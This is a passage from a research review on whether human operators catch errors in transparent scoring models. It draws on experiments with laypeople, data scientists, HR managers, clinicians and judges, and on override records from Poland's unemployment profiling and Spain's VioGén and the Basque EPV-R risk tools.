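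It is unclear how good the corrected prices were, because the experiment had no group without a model and the invented apartments had no sale prices to compare with. The message appeared only on the two apartments where the model failed badly. An office would first need a way to recognise unusual cases, and its warnings would sometimes appear on cases where the score was right, which might lead people to change correct results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but did not test this.

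### Why seeing the weights made correction harder

The researchers offer two explanations that may both be true. One is information overload. A screen with weights has more numbers on it, and people who attend to them may overlook that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. This fits the results of the warning, which drew attention back to the bathrooms. It also fits the third experiment, in which people had to study every apartment before any weights appeared.

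But the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of inputs on how well people corrected the unusual prices, which is why they used only the two-input model in the fourth experiment. If the amount of information were all that mattered, eight weights should have distracted people more than two. Two weights and a subtraction are also not much to read. Perhaps doing the calculation takes up people's attention. Someone multiplying 3 by $350,000 treats the bathrooms as a number and may not wonder who would want them.

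The other explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants made their final estimate with their own guess of the model's price still on the screen. Those who had the two weights could guess well, so their guesses were close to $1.5 million. Those who had no weights guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model's price would reflect the strange layout. If anchoring explains the results, being good at simulation worked against people. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was instead their own first estimate of the sale price. Anchoring on the guess cannot be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment had no such guess and seeing the weights was still a disadvantage for people without the warning.

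A lack of technical knowledge is a third possibility. The instructions explained the formula in plain English and included the sentence "Each bathroom is worth $350,000". A layperson could easily take this as the price of a bathroom in any apartment, and the instructions did nothing to discourage that reading. An analyst would know that the figure depends on the other inputs in the formula, just as the vaccination weight does in Lipton's flu example.

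Ignorance of statistics cannot be the only cause, though. The researchers assigned people at random, so those who saw the weights and those who didn't should have known about equally little statistics, but those who didn't see them corrected the model more. The warning taught no statistics either, yet it removed most or all of the disadvantage by pointing to two numbers already on the screen.

Technical knowledge may still determine who benefits from seeing the weights. The researchers used the formula to find the model's weakness. They saw that it would put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms if everything else stayed the same, and they designed the unusual apartments around this. They note that this would have been much harder with a black box. But besides their training, they had the advantage of looking for a failure and being free to consider any apartment, while participants priced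 one apartment after another and had no particular reason to expect trouble. The experiments did not measure anyone's technical knowledge, so they cannot show how much of the contrast between researchers and participants it explains. Studies that compare people with different technical backgrounds are better suited to that question.

### How far the apartment results reach

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and more than 97 percent of their earlier work there had been approved. They received a fixed payment of $1.00 to $2.50, regardless of accuracy. A pretrial officer or caseworker has more reason to look for errors and more experience with the cases.

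The unusual apartments all differed in the same way: they had too many bathrooms, and the model's price was too high. An operator who has to notice a missing fact or a score that is too low faces a different task. The researchers also measured correction by how far people moved from the model's price, so someone who distrusted the price for a bad reason counted the same as someone who noticed the bathrooms.

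The particular models may also have affected the results. People with the two-input model could see six facts that it did not use, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that some may have thought it too crude. The eight-input model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms. This adjusts for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, but it could look like a mistake to someone who expects more rooms to cost more. The researchers warn that results might differ with other tasks, other kinds of model and more expert users.

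### A weight for every word

A linear model can also be too large for people to simulate, even if each weight is easy to read. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) studied a logistic regression that classifies hotel reviews as genuine or fake by giving each word a weight. The model is right 87.8 percent of the time and people about 60 percent, so participants had few reliable opinions of their own.

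About 25 online workers saw the weights as highlighted words in each training review, and a similar number saw no highlights. Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in 90 minutes. For each review, they guessed the model's verdict and then tried to reword the text to lower the model's confidence in that verdict. They could watch the verdict and the confidence change as they typed, so they could explore the model much more than the apartment participants could.

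The weights did not help participants predict the model's verdict. Participants guessed correctly 54.5 percent of the time with highlights and 53.1 percent without, only slightly better than tossing a coin.

The highlights did help with rewording. While they were on the screen, participants lowered the model's confidence by 21.3 percentage points on average, compared with 8.0 points for those who saw none. In the test reviews, where nobody saw highlights, the reductions were 8.9 and 5.9 points. It is uncertain whether this smaller difference is real, because the paper's text reports it as significant at the 5 percent level, but the results table marks it as significant only at the 10 percent level and gives a margin of error that includes zero.

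Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations without understanding how the model combines them. For example, someone might learn that "my" and "family" make the model more likely to classify a review as fake, and delete them, but be unable to weigh those words against the rest of the text. This would explain why participants could lower the model's confidence but not predict its classification. The model also fails Lipton's test of simulatability, since nobody can add up the weights of a whole hotel review in a reasonable time. The result is therefore stronger evidence about long formulas than about a table of points that fits on a page.

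The same study found a larger lasting benefit from showing people a short list of words. The researchers trained a linear model to imitate a neural network that did the same job, then showed people the 20 strongest words for each verdict, along with highlights. In the test reviews, these participants reversed 31.6 percent of the network's verdicts, compared with 12.4 percent for people who had received no explanation. The participants who saw the list were no better at guessing the verdicts in advance.

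### Better predictions from facts in a table

People seem to do better when the inputs are a few facts in a table. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked students to predict the output of a neural network that classifies people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. The network is not transparent, but one of the explanations was a small linear formula, produced by a method called LIME, that approximates the network's behaviour around a single case. The students saw five inputs with their weights, a starting value and the total, much like a points score.

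Before they saw any explanations, students predicted the network's output correctly about 71 percent of the time on average. LIME explanations improved their accuracy by 11 percentage points. For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, LIME improved accuracy by only 1 point, which could easily have been chance.

To measure simulation rather than the students' own knowledge of the subject, the researchers chose cases that the network got wrong half the time. A student who ignored the network and judged every person's income correctly would have matched its output only half the time. The researchers also tested students on the same cases before and after the explanations, so easier cases cannot account for the improvement.

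The evidence is still thin. Only 32 students took part, and the true improvement could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on both income records and film reviews, and this was the only one of the ten combinations with a clear gain, which makes it more likely that the gain was due to chance. The students had all taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations relied on ideas such as conditional probability. Their ratings of an explanation did not predict whether they would answer correctly.

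Neither the hotel study nor the income study asked people to notice a wrong output. This matters because, in the apartment study, the participants who were best at simulating the model were not the best at correcting errors.

### More recent experiments

There seems to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026 of the apartment experiments. The closest recent study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), repeated a different experiment with bike rentals and found that showing people an additive model's curves had no significant effect on whether they chose to use it. This result is consistent with the apartment experiments, where participants didn't follow the clear model more closely, but the study didn't test whether people notice errors.

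Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, looked for a better format than a list of weights. They borrowed a method from property valuers, who start with a similar house whose price they know and adjust it for each difference. In their studies, people were more accurate with these step-by-step adjustments than with a linear regression. Applied to the three-bathroom apartment, the method might start from the practice apartment that sold for $849,000, take off $24,000 for the smaller floor area and then add $700,000 for two bathrooms, so a reader would see a single step nearly double the price. However, the model in those studies was opaque, and whether such a display would help people catch an error like this one is still untested.

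Users of additive models have to read graphs, and a single curve for each input cannot show that one input's effect depends on another. Bike rentals, for example, peak at commuting times on working days but around midday on days off. Designers can add a heatmap for each pair of inputs that interact, or draw separate curves for working days and days off. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a small user study of these two formats. The 25 participants answered two multiple-choice questions per format about how the predicted number of rentals changes with the hour.

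Participants gave correct answers 54 percent of the time with the separate curves and 34 percent with the heatmaps. The harder question asked how long it takes for the prediction to fall by 50 rentals. Ten people got it right with the curves, and three with the heatmaps.

The comparison was not entirely fair. Participants had five practice questions on curves from a simpler model but none on heatmaps, and everyone answered the questions about curves first. Few participants were laypeople, and 13 of the 25 described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning or data analysis. The published percentages imply that these 13 gave 17 correct answers out of 26 with the curves and 8 with the heatmaps. The other 12, who were less experienced, gave 10 correct answers out of 24 with the curves and 9 with the heatmaps, so they got most questions wrong with both.

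## Experiments with professionals and with people of different technical knowledge

Participants in the apartment experiments did not need to know statistics or the property trade, so better-qualified operators might have caught the error. Operators can be better qualified through technical knowledge or domain knowledge. An analyst has technical knowledge, such as what a weight is and how a formula turns inputs into a result. A pretrial officer with twenty years in the job has domain knowledge, such as why people miss court dates. Either may also have confidence, a belief in one's own ability that can be mistaken.

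The three are hard to separate in experiments. Researchers can randomly assign who sees a model's weights but not who becomes a psychiatrist, so they have to compare people who already differ, usually in more than one way. Data scientists, for example, know more about models than caseworkers do, but they may also be quicker at arithmetic and more used to reading charts.

### Data scientists and the curves of an additive model

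If technical knowledge were enough, data scientists should have little trouble with a transparent model. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from 1994 American census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used an additive model, and the other five used a more complex model with SHAP, a program that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. All eleven received a printed tutorial.

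The researchers had planted faults in the data, based on problems that other data scientists had described from their work. For 10 percent of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average in the data, which made the predictions spike at that age. The chart for age showed the spike, and common sense is enough to doubt it, since few people's earning prospects jump at 38 and drop back at 39.

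The researchers asked each participant directly how age was related to income and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, which only four of the eleven showed. One participant with the additive model saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person questioned a list of job types that included "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate types. Participants did better on a more familiar problem, with ten doubting that a model built on 1994 data would work well today. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

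Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and two tools. They asked participants what the score on each chart's axis represented. Depending on the chart, 2 to 6 percent described it accurately, and about half did not understand it at all. Many thought it was the model's prediction. These figures combine both tools, so they may overstate the difficulty of the additive model's charts.

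Misreading this axis can lead someone to misjudge a person. When the outcome is yes or no, an additive model usually adds up its contributions on a scale called log-odds, then converts the total to a probability. A contribution of +1 raises one person's probability from 50 to 73 percent, but another's from 5 to only about 12 percent. Someone who reads +1 as a fixed number of percentage points will think that the input raises both probabilities by the same amount.

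The additive model did have advantages over SHAP. Its users answered more of the multiple-choice questions about the charts correctly and reported less mental effort. The researchers also gave about half of the participants charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, and those using the additive model were more sceptical than those using SHAP. However, few people wrote down any suspicion, and those with the rearranged labels were about as willing to deploy the model as those with the correct ones. An officer may similarly doubt a score without overriding it.

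People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it cannot show that experience was the cause. In the small 2026 study of bike-rental charts, self-described experts also read the curves better than the other participants.

Most of the eleven data scientists had never worked with these census records, so they had technical knowledge but only everyday knowledge of the subject. That was enough to read many of the charts. But at the spike at 38, they needed to stop and ask whether the curve made sense, and most had come to trust the charts too much to do so.

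### Faith in numbers

Technical knowledge can make numbers seem more informative than they are. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 American students on an AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The students had to do well on a knowledge test to take part, so the difference in technical knowledge does not rest on self-ratings alone. The two groups were similar in age and level of education.

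Participants watched videos of three robots that had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots moved identically and differed only in the text they displayed. One gave a reason for each move in ordinary English, and another only announced the move ("I will move right"). The third displayed a row of unlabeled numbers, which were the program's estimates of how good each available move was. The researchers did not tell participants what the numbers meant.

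Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. Both groups found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, but the students still ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one with the announcements. The online workers preferred the announcements on the other four qualities but showed no clear preference on intelligence.

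Their written answers suggest that the groups had different reasons for respecting the numbers. Many students believed they could use them to diagnose a fault, even if they could not say what the numbers meant. Some online workers took the difficulty of understanding them as a sign of quality. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the robot's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." A few students worked out that each number belonged to a possible move and that the robot chose the move with the highest number. But even they could not have learned from the numbers why one move was better than another.

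The points in a fraud score have labels, which should make them easier to interpret. But a caseworker with some training in statistics may still assume that the designers carefully calculated the 2 points for a shared address, when they might simply have chosen the number.

Ehsan and colleagues measured only participants' impressions and did not ask them to answer factual questions about the robots or identify bad moves. The students and the online workers probably differed in more than their knowledge of AI, for example in their reasons for taking part.

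General ability with numbers may help an operator more than knowledge of AI. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) examined people who tried out software that builds predictive models automatically. The participants took tests of numeracy, with questions such as how many people out of 100 would get a disease if the chance is 10 percent. Another test measured whether they check the first answer that comes to mind. One of its questions was how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

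People who did better on these tests were more likely to report that they could make sense of the software's results. Self-rated expertise in data science made no significant difference. Participants' ratings of how well they could make sense of a result and how well they could explain where it came from formed two separate statistical groups, which fits Broniatowski's example of the driver and the check-engine light.

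Only 38 people completed all the questionnaires, and the study measured only perceived understanding, so this is weak evidence. Still, it matches what the benefits office requires of its staff. A caseworker who wants to know how many flagged claims are honest has to compare 95 with 40, but she doesn't need to know how a neural network learns.

### HR managers and a recruiting dashboard

Comparisons within one profession are more informative, because the participants know roughly the same kind of work. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a mock-up of a dashboard that ranked job applicants. The dashboard came from a software company's advertisement. In the original, the top-ranked applicant had an A grade but a much lower skill match than the applicants below, and nothing on the screen explained the ranking.

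All the managers first judged the dashboard without any explanation. They then saw a version with one of three additions, which the researchers assigned at random:

- "Important features" listed what had influenced an applicant's assessment.
- "What if?" described a change that would have led to a different result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.
- "Ranking criteria" summarised what the system generally treated as important.

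The researchers measured perceived understanding with ratings of qualities such as transparency, comprehensibility and usefulness. All three additions raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The improvement was statistically significant only among managers who rated their own AI literacy as medium or high.

To measure tested understanding, the researchers gave the managers five statements about the dashboard, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". The managers could answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". Someone who guessed every time would get 1.7 right on average. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five, before and after the addition, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

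| Addition | Low self-rated literacy | Medium self-rated literacy | High self-rated literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| What if? | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Four of the five significant changes were for the worse, even though managers' ratings rose with every addition. An employer relying on the ratings would have concluded that all three explanations worked.

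The size of the one large gain is uncertain. Kalff and Simbeck point out that these managers started unusually low, at 1.98, while the other two groups with high self-rated literacy started at 2.29 and 2.48. Random assignment should have put all three close together. A group that starts low by chance tends to do better the next time, with or without help. If these managers had started at 2.4, their gain would have been about 0.95 instead of 1.37. So the list of features may well have helped them, but probably by less than the table shows.

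The ranking criteria lowered scores at every level of literacy. This matters for transparent models because a general account of how the system ranks people is the closest of the three to a published rule. Kalff and Simbeck believe that the detail overwhelmed the managers. The criteria may instead have made managers feel informed, so that they answered "yes" or "no" when the screen supported neither answer. The averages fit both explanations. A summary of criteria is also vaguer than a table of points, from which the reader can work out a result.

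The order of the screens may account for some of the decline. Everyone saw the plain dashboard first, so the managers may have been tired or bored when they reached the second. But that would not explain why the three versions had different effects, since the order was the same in all of them.

The study's three columns are also weaker evidence about technical knowledge than they appear, because the managers assessed their own literacy. They rated, for example, how well they could "explain how machine learning works at a general level". On the plain dashboard, managers in the high group answered fewer questions correctly (1.98 to 2.48) than managers in the low group (2.70 to 2.93). Kalff and Simbeck interpret this as overconfidence. If they are right, an employer who chose overseers by asking who understood AI might pick people who were worse at reading the dashboard.

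The dashboard was not a transparent model, because its ranking had no complete rule that the managers could follow. The managers also did not have to accept or reject a ranking, so the experiment measured how well they read the screen but did not test whether they would have caught a bad recommendation.

### Clinicians and wrong recommendations

An experiment on antidepressants included wrong recommendations, and its participants had the domain knowledge to recognise them. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, recruited 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose a drug in 17 cases based on five invented patients. Five cases had no recommendation. In the other 12, the screen showed a recommended drug and four alternatives.

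The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, made one in three wrong, and presented them as the output of machine-learning models. One recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient whose description included hypertensive heart disease, although published guidelines recommend other drugs over it for such patients. Like the participants in the apartment experiments, the clinicians had been given the fact they needed to spot the error.

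Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. Without a recommendation, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average. With a correct recommendation, they averaged 0.384, not a significant improvement, and with a wrong one, 0.299, a significant decline. Over all twelve cases with a recommendation, they averaged 0.356, almost the same as without one. Someone who accepted every recommendation, including the third that were wrong, would have scored 0.667.

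So the clinicians benefited little from correct recommendations and still did somewhat worse after wrong ones. Their average confidence in their decisions was about the same in both cases, at 3.65 on a five-point scale after a correct recommendation and 3.62 after a wrong one. Telling them to look again whenever they felt unsure would therefore have done little to catch the errors.

The screen also showed different explanations for the recommendation. The next table gives the clinicians' average scores when the recommendation was wrong.

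| Explanation of the wrong recommendation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.298 |
| A statement that the recommendation was based on diagnosis codes | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to it | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb for prescribing that applied to the patient | 0.327 |

The four facts most resemble what a points score displays, and clinicians scored lowest when they saw them. Only this result was significantly below the 0.357 that clinicians achieved on their own, after correction for multiple comparisons. However, the scores in the table did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore shows that a list of contributing facts failed to protect clinicians from a wrong recommendation, but not that the list did more harm than no explanation.

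Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have relied more on the four facts because the list was so short. The rules of thumb gave doctors more to check. For example, a doctor can check the rule that sedating drugs suit patients with insomnia against both the patient and the drug. This would fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer, but the difference in scores is too uncertain to support it.

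The clinicians also rated how familiar they were with machine learning. Those who were "not at all familiar" chose the recommended drug 34 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those who were "extremely familiar". More familiar clinicians were more confident and slightly less accurate. However, some of those who claimed great familiarity may not have read the cases carefully. Their 5 percent is very close to the roughly 4 percent expected from picking at random among the 24 drugs, and the researchers recruited through social media over two days and gave each participant a $20 gift card. We should therefore be cautious about concluding that technical knowledge makes doctors too sure of themselves.

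Two features of the design make it hard to apply the results to a points score. First, the screen attributed each recommendation to a different model so that clinicians would not judge the models' overall accuracy, whereas an operator who uses the same score for months may learn its weak points. Second, the standard of correctness is open to dispute. All five specialists came from the north-eastern United States, and by their standard the average clinician, working alone, chose a drug that was worse than "fair".

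Nearly everyone in the experiment had domain knowledge, and there was no comparison group of laypeople, so the experiment can't show how much that knowledge helped. Clinicians may have resisted many wrong recommendations that would have misled laypeople.

To separate the effects of technical and domain knowledge, researchers would need four groups: people with both kinds of knowledge, people with only technical knowledge, people with only domain knowledge, and people with neither. All four groups would need to look for the same planted errors in the same transparent model, and the researchers would need to test participants' knowledge instead of asking them to rate it. None of the experiments here had this design.

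### Judges and the Public Safety Assessment

Judges have domain knowledge, and the Public Safety Assessment gives them a score calculated by a public rule. Imai and colleagues tested the tool on real cases in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). According to a later paper on the same trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the judge at the first hearing after an arrest either releases the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return) or requires cash bail. The judge can add conditions such as drug testing or an order to stay away from someone. A person who has to post cash bail may still go free before trial, so the decision does not determine who stays in jail.

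The trial compared the decisions the judge made when given the tool's recommendation with those made without it. This test is more realistic than a mock-up, but it is harder to tell which decisions were right. If a judge requires bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway, nobody can observe the mistake.

Random assignment can solve this problem. Suppose arrested people are randomly assigned to two groups of 1,000, and the judge sees the recommendation only for the second group.

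| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bonds | 700 | 720 |
| Of these, arrested again | 150 | 160 |
| Of these, not arrested again | 550 | 560 |

Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, but if chance decided who went into which group, the number should be about the same in both. The groups can therefore be compared without knowing it. In the second group, ten more people who stayed out of trouble received a bond, so the recommendation must have spared about ten people an unnecessary demand for bail. By the same reasoning, it led the judge to release about ten more people who were then arrested again.

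Whether such a result would be an improvement depends on how many unnecessary demands for bail are as bad as one new arrest, which cannot be determined from the data. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a second randomised trial of the tool in Utah. It assigns values to the possible outcomes, then compares judges alone, judges with the score, and the score alone.

Both trials can measure how receiving the score affects a judge, but not how much the judge gains from being able to follow the score's rule. To measure that gain, researchers would have to give some judges the score with its table of points and others the score alone, as in the apartment experiments.

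A judge can make better decisions without detecting any errors if she accepts every recommendation from a score that predicts better than she does. To count detected errors, researchers therefore have to know which scores were wrong. The Utah trial may be more useful for this purpose, since its researchers had all the information that the judges had when they decided. They could look for cases in which the file contradicted the score and see what the judge did.

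## Scoring tools in use: override records and operators' own accounts

Outside a trial, an agency seldom knows which of its scores were wrong, but its software can count how often staff changed a result. In Poland's employment offices, counsellors changed about 6 results in every 1,000. What that figure shows depends on what the counsellors could see, how long they had and what happened if they disagreed, though critics often treat a low count as proof that nobody was checking.

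### Twenty-four questions in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, every public employment office in Poland had to use a computer program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called assistance profiles. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers. The first profile was for people with the best prospects of finding work, the second for those with average prospects and the third for those with the worst. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, reports in its article *Poland* that about two-thirds of people were put in the second profile and around 30 percent in the third.

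People in the second profile could get the widest range of help, such as vocational training and subsidised jobs. Those in the third could use none of the regular measures, and offices rarely ran the special programmes intended for them.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska reconstructed the program's scoring system in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person*. The program had 24 questions, and each answer earned between 0 and 8 points. Eight answers, including age and disability, came from registration records, and the counsellor entered the other 16. Out of a maximum of 155 points, a total above 22 put someone in the second profile, and a total above 59 put them in the third. Civil servants wrote most of the questionnaire, and a statistician then revised it slightly.

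| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| What is your main reason for registering? | A pre-retirement benefit | 8 |
| | Social assistance | 5 |
| | Health insurance | 4 |
| | Unemployment benefit | 2 |
| | Job offers or training | 0 |
| Would you register if you already had health insurance? | No | 4 |
| Do you expect to find work on your own soon? | No, the office should find me work | 7 |
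| Sex (from the records) | Woman | 1 |

Anyone with this table can find something to object to. A person who registered mainly for health insurance, and says so in answer to both questions, gets 8 points for one fact. If the other answers add up to 55, those 8 points bring the total to 63 and move the person from the second profile to the third. A woman whose other answers add up to 59 also moves from the second profile to the third because of the single point she gets for her sex.

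This model was transparent in form, but the ministry kept the scoring rule secret. The law specified only that there would be three profiles. A Polish news site published the leaked questionnaire and some staff materials in 2014, but the ministry still refused to release the scoring. In October 2015 the Polish digital-rights foundation Panoptykon published a report criticising the system's lack of transparency and its discriminatory effects (described in Panoptykon, 2016). The foundation also took the ministry to court over the scoring rules and won in 2016.

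Counsellors saw the questions, the permitted answers and the resulting profile, but it is less clear whether they knew how many points each answer carried. The ministry gave them a manual, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska list the scores among the information the ministry kept confidential. Some counsellors may therefore have used the model for years without seeing its scoring rule, even though it was simple enough to apply by hand.

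Even after the rule was published, some of its flaws remained hidden. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading*, found that the data about unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, a statistical method for measuring a trait from people's answers. The designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses.

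### Six changes in a thousand

Counsellors could change a profile, but they had to type in a justification. The software displayed a reminder, highlighted in green, that it recorded every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that, by the ministry's figures, counsellors had altered 0.58 percent of all profiles, although 49.3 percent of counsellors had done so at least once.

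These two numbers are consistent, as an example shows. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. If 100 counsellors each profiled 234 people, they would produce 23,400 profiles and change 0.58 percent of them, or about 136. Divided among the 49 counsellors who ever made a change, that is fewer than three each. So about half of the counsellors had rejected at least one result in writing, but they hardly ever did it again.

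They had little time to find more. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the sixteen questions. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes at most. Soon after the launch, researchers for Panoptykon's report visited one understaffed office and heard of seven-minute interviews and 60 to 70 people a day. Many interviews took place in shared rooms, where a person might not want to mention an illness or a conviction.

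The manual allowed counsellors to depart from the result if they sensed a "discrepancy" between a jobseeker's attitude and answers. This would help them catch someone who was lying, but not recognise an unfair score for someone who had answered honestly. The ministry also advised counsellors to hide the list of permitted answers from jobseekers, again to guard against dishonest answers.

Because the list was hidden from jobseekers, they could not see which answer the counsellor had ticked or correct it. They also had no right of appeal against the profile. One told the researchers that he had not known he was being profiled, and he seemed surprised that profiles existed.

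The EDPS adds that counsellors had insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny by their superiors. These claims are plausible but hard to trace. The only source the EDPS cites for the system is an AlgorithmWatch article, which does not mention training or a prohibition. AlgorithmWatch does report that counsellors mostly lacked time to consider results in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the same system, also found that organisational factors, along with policy, professional and technological ones, affected how well frontline staff could oversee it.

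AlgorithmWatch reports that in an official evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. These answers make it hard to conclude that staff left 99.4 percent of profiles unchanged because they trusted them. However, the survey asked offices, not individual counsellors, and an office that finds a tool useless may still agree with most of its results.

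The state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government should not have decided by itself which data the tool would use. The government then abolished profiling.

### Changes that the log did not count

Counsellors could also affect the profile before the computer calculated it. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work and offered 22 answers. Homelessness and a criminal record were not among them, although counsellors heard both repeatedly.

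Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe three ways counsellors dealt with homeless clients. Some ticked whichever listed option seemed closest. One chose "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was the missing address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if she thought it was hygiene. Others asked further questions until they found a difficulty that was on the list, such as poor health. The third way was to make sure the client ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score.

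Conditional answers caused similar trouble. A man might be willing to commute three hours a day, but only for a good wage, and the counsellor had to decide within seconds whether that counted as readiness to commute. She might also skip a question because she thought she knew the answer. If the file showed that someone had turned down several jobs, she could tick a lack of motivation without asking why.

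The software recorded an override when a counsellor changed the profile assigned by the automatic score, for example by moving a homeless client to the third profile. It did not count choosing or skipping answers as an override. A counsellor who chose answers with a particular profile in mind would have had no reason to change the result afterwards, so the log would show that she had accepted it. Choosing answers this way was not necessarily a good check on the score. If she did not know how many points each answer carried, she could not tell how much it would affect the result, and a hasty assumption about a client's motivation would have added an error.

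Counsellors could also get round the result afterwards. In exceptional cases, the law let offices give people in the first profile some of the help reserved for the second. One manager called this "picking raisins". The offices received money for good employment figures, so he told his staff to find motivated people in the first profile and give them training. Those people kept their original profile, so the log recorded no change.

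Staff had an incentive to leave a third-profile result unchanged. They met these clients as rarely as twice a year, and one counsellor called it "a big plus" that she did not have to take care of them, since it left her more time for people she could help. That may have been a good use of her time, but an operator who gains from a classification has less reason to ask whether it is correct. A client wrongly placed in the third profile would also have had less contact with the counsellor, the only person who could change the result.

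### Spain's VioGén and the 95 percent

Police in Spain use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence against women who have reported abuse. Officers then choose protection measures that match the level of risk. At the lowest levels, they occasionally check on the woman discreetly, and at the highest, the measures include giving her an alarm button.

VioGén may be a simple points score, but outsiders cannot confirm it. In a written statement cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has been in charge of the tool since its early stages, called it a "simple algorithm" that gives more weight to items that studies have linked to repeated violence. He declined to disclose the formula, whereas the Public Safety Assessment's table of points is public. According to a newspaper report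 reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on harm involving AI, the Spanish government has not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and has refused an outside audit.

Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* describes an attempt to examine the tool from outside. Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, had been offering the interior ministry a free and confidential internal audit since 2018, without result. In 2021 it decided to reverse engineer the tool with the Ana Bella Foundation, which meant inferring how it works without access to its rule. Eticas reports that officers keep the automatic result in 95 percent of cases, and argues that the decision is therefore left to an algorithm.

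AlgorithmWatch attributes the same 95 percent figure to a 2014 study, so Eticas may have taken the figure for its audit from that study. If so, the two publications provide only one piece of evidence, and it describes police practice from more than a decade ago.

The inference is also doubtful because officers may be unable to lower a score. According to AlgorithmWatch, they can raise it by hand if they see a higher risk. If that is the only change they can make, the 95 percent includes every case in which an officer thought the score was too high. Suppose the tool assesses 100 women and scores five too low and five too high. An officer who judged every case correctly would raise the five low scores and leave the other 95 unchanged, which matches the Spanish figure.

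Supporting Eticas's conclusion would require knowing how many of the unchanged scores were wrong. Of the women Eticas interviewed, 80 percent reported problems with VioGén, which is a reason to suspect that some scores were wrong, but general complaints about the system do not show that any particular score was. Eticas also reports that only 35 percent of women knew their risk score, and a woman who has not been told that the police rate her risk as low cannot tell them what they have overlooked.

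### The Basque scale in front of a judge

Police in the Basque Country use a different tool, a points score called the EPV-R, to assess the risk of severe violence against a partner. In AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, Oskar Fernandez, a chief inspector in the Basque police, explains that the scale has 20 questions and a maximum of 48 points. Some questions are worth one point, while those with more predictive value are worth up to three. Officers have to ask at least twelve questions, including six of the more predictive ones.

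The police include the result as evidence in every report they send to the judge, who must reconcile it with her own opinion of the danger. The tool was designed for police officers, and judges began using it only later. The EDPS writes that both groups reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the result, were unsure how to use it in their decisions, and sometimes followed it without evaluating it critically.

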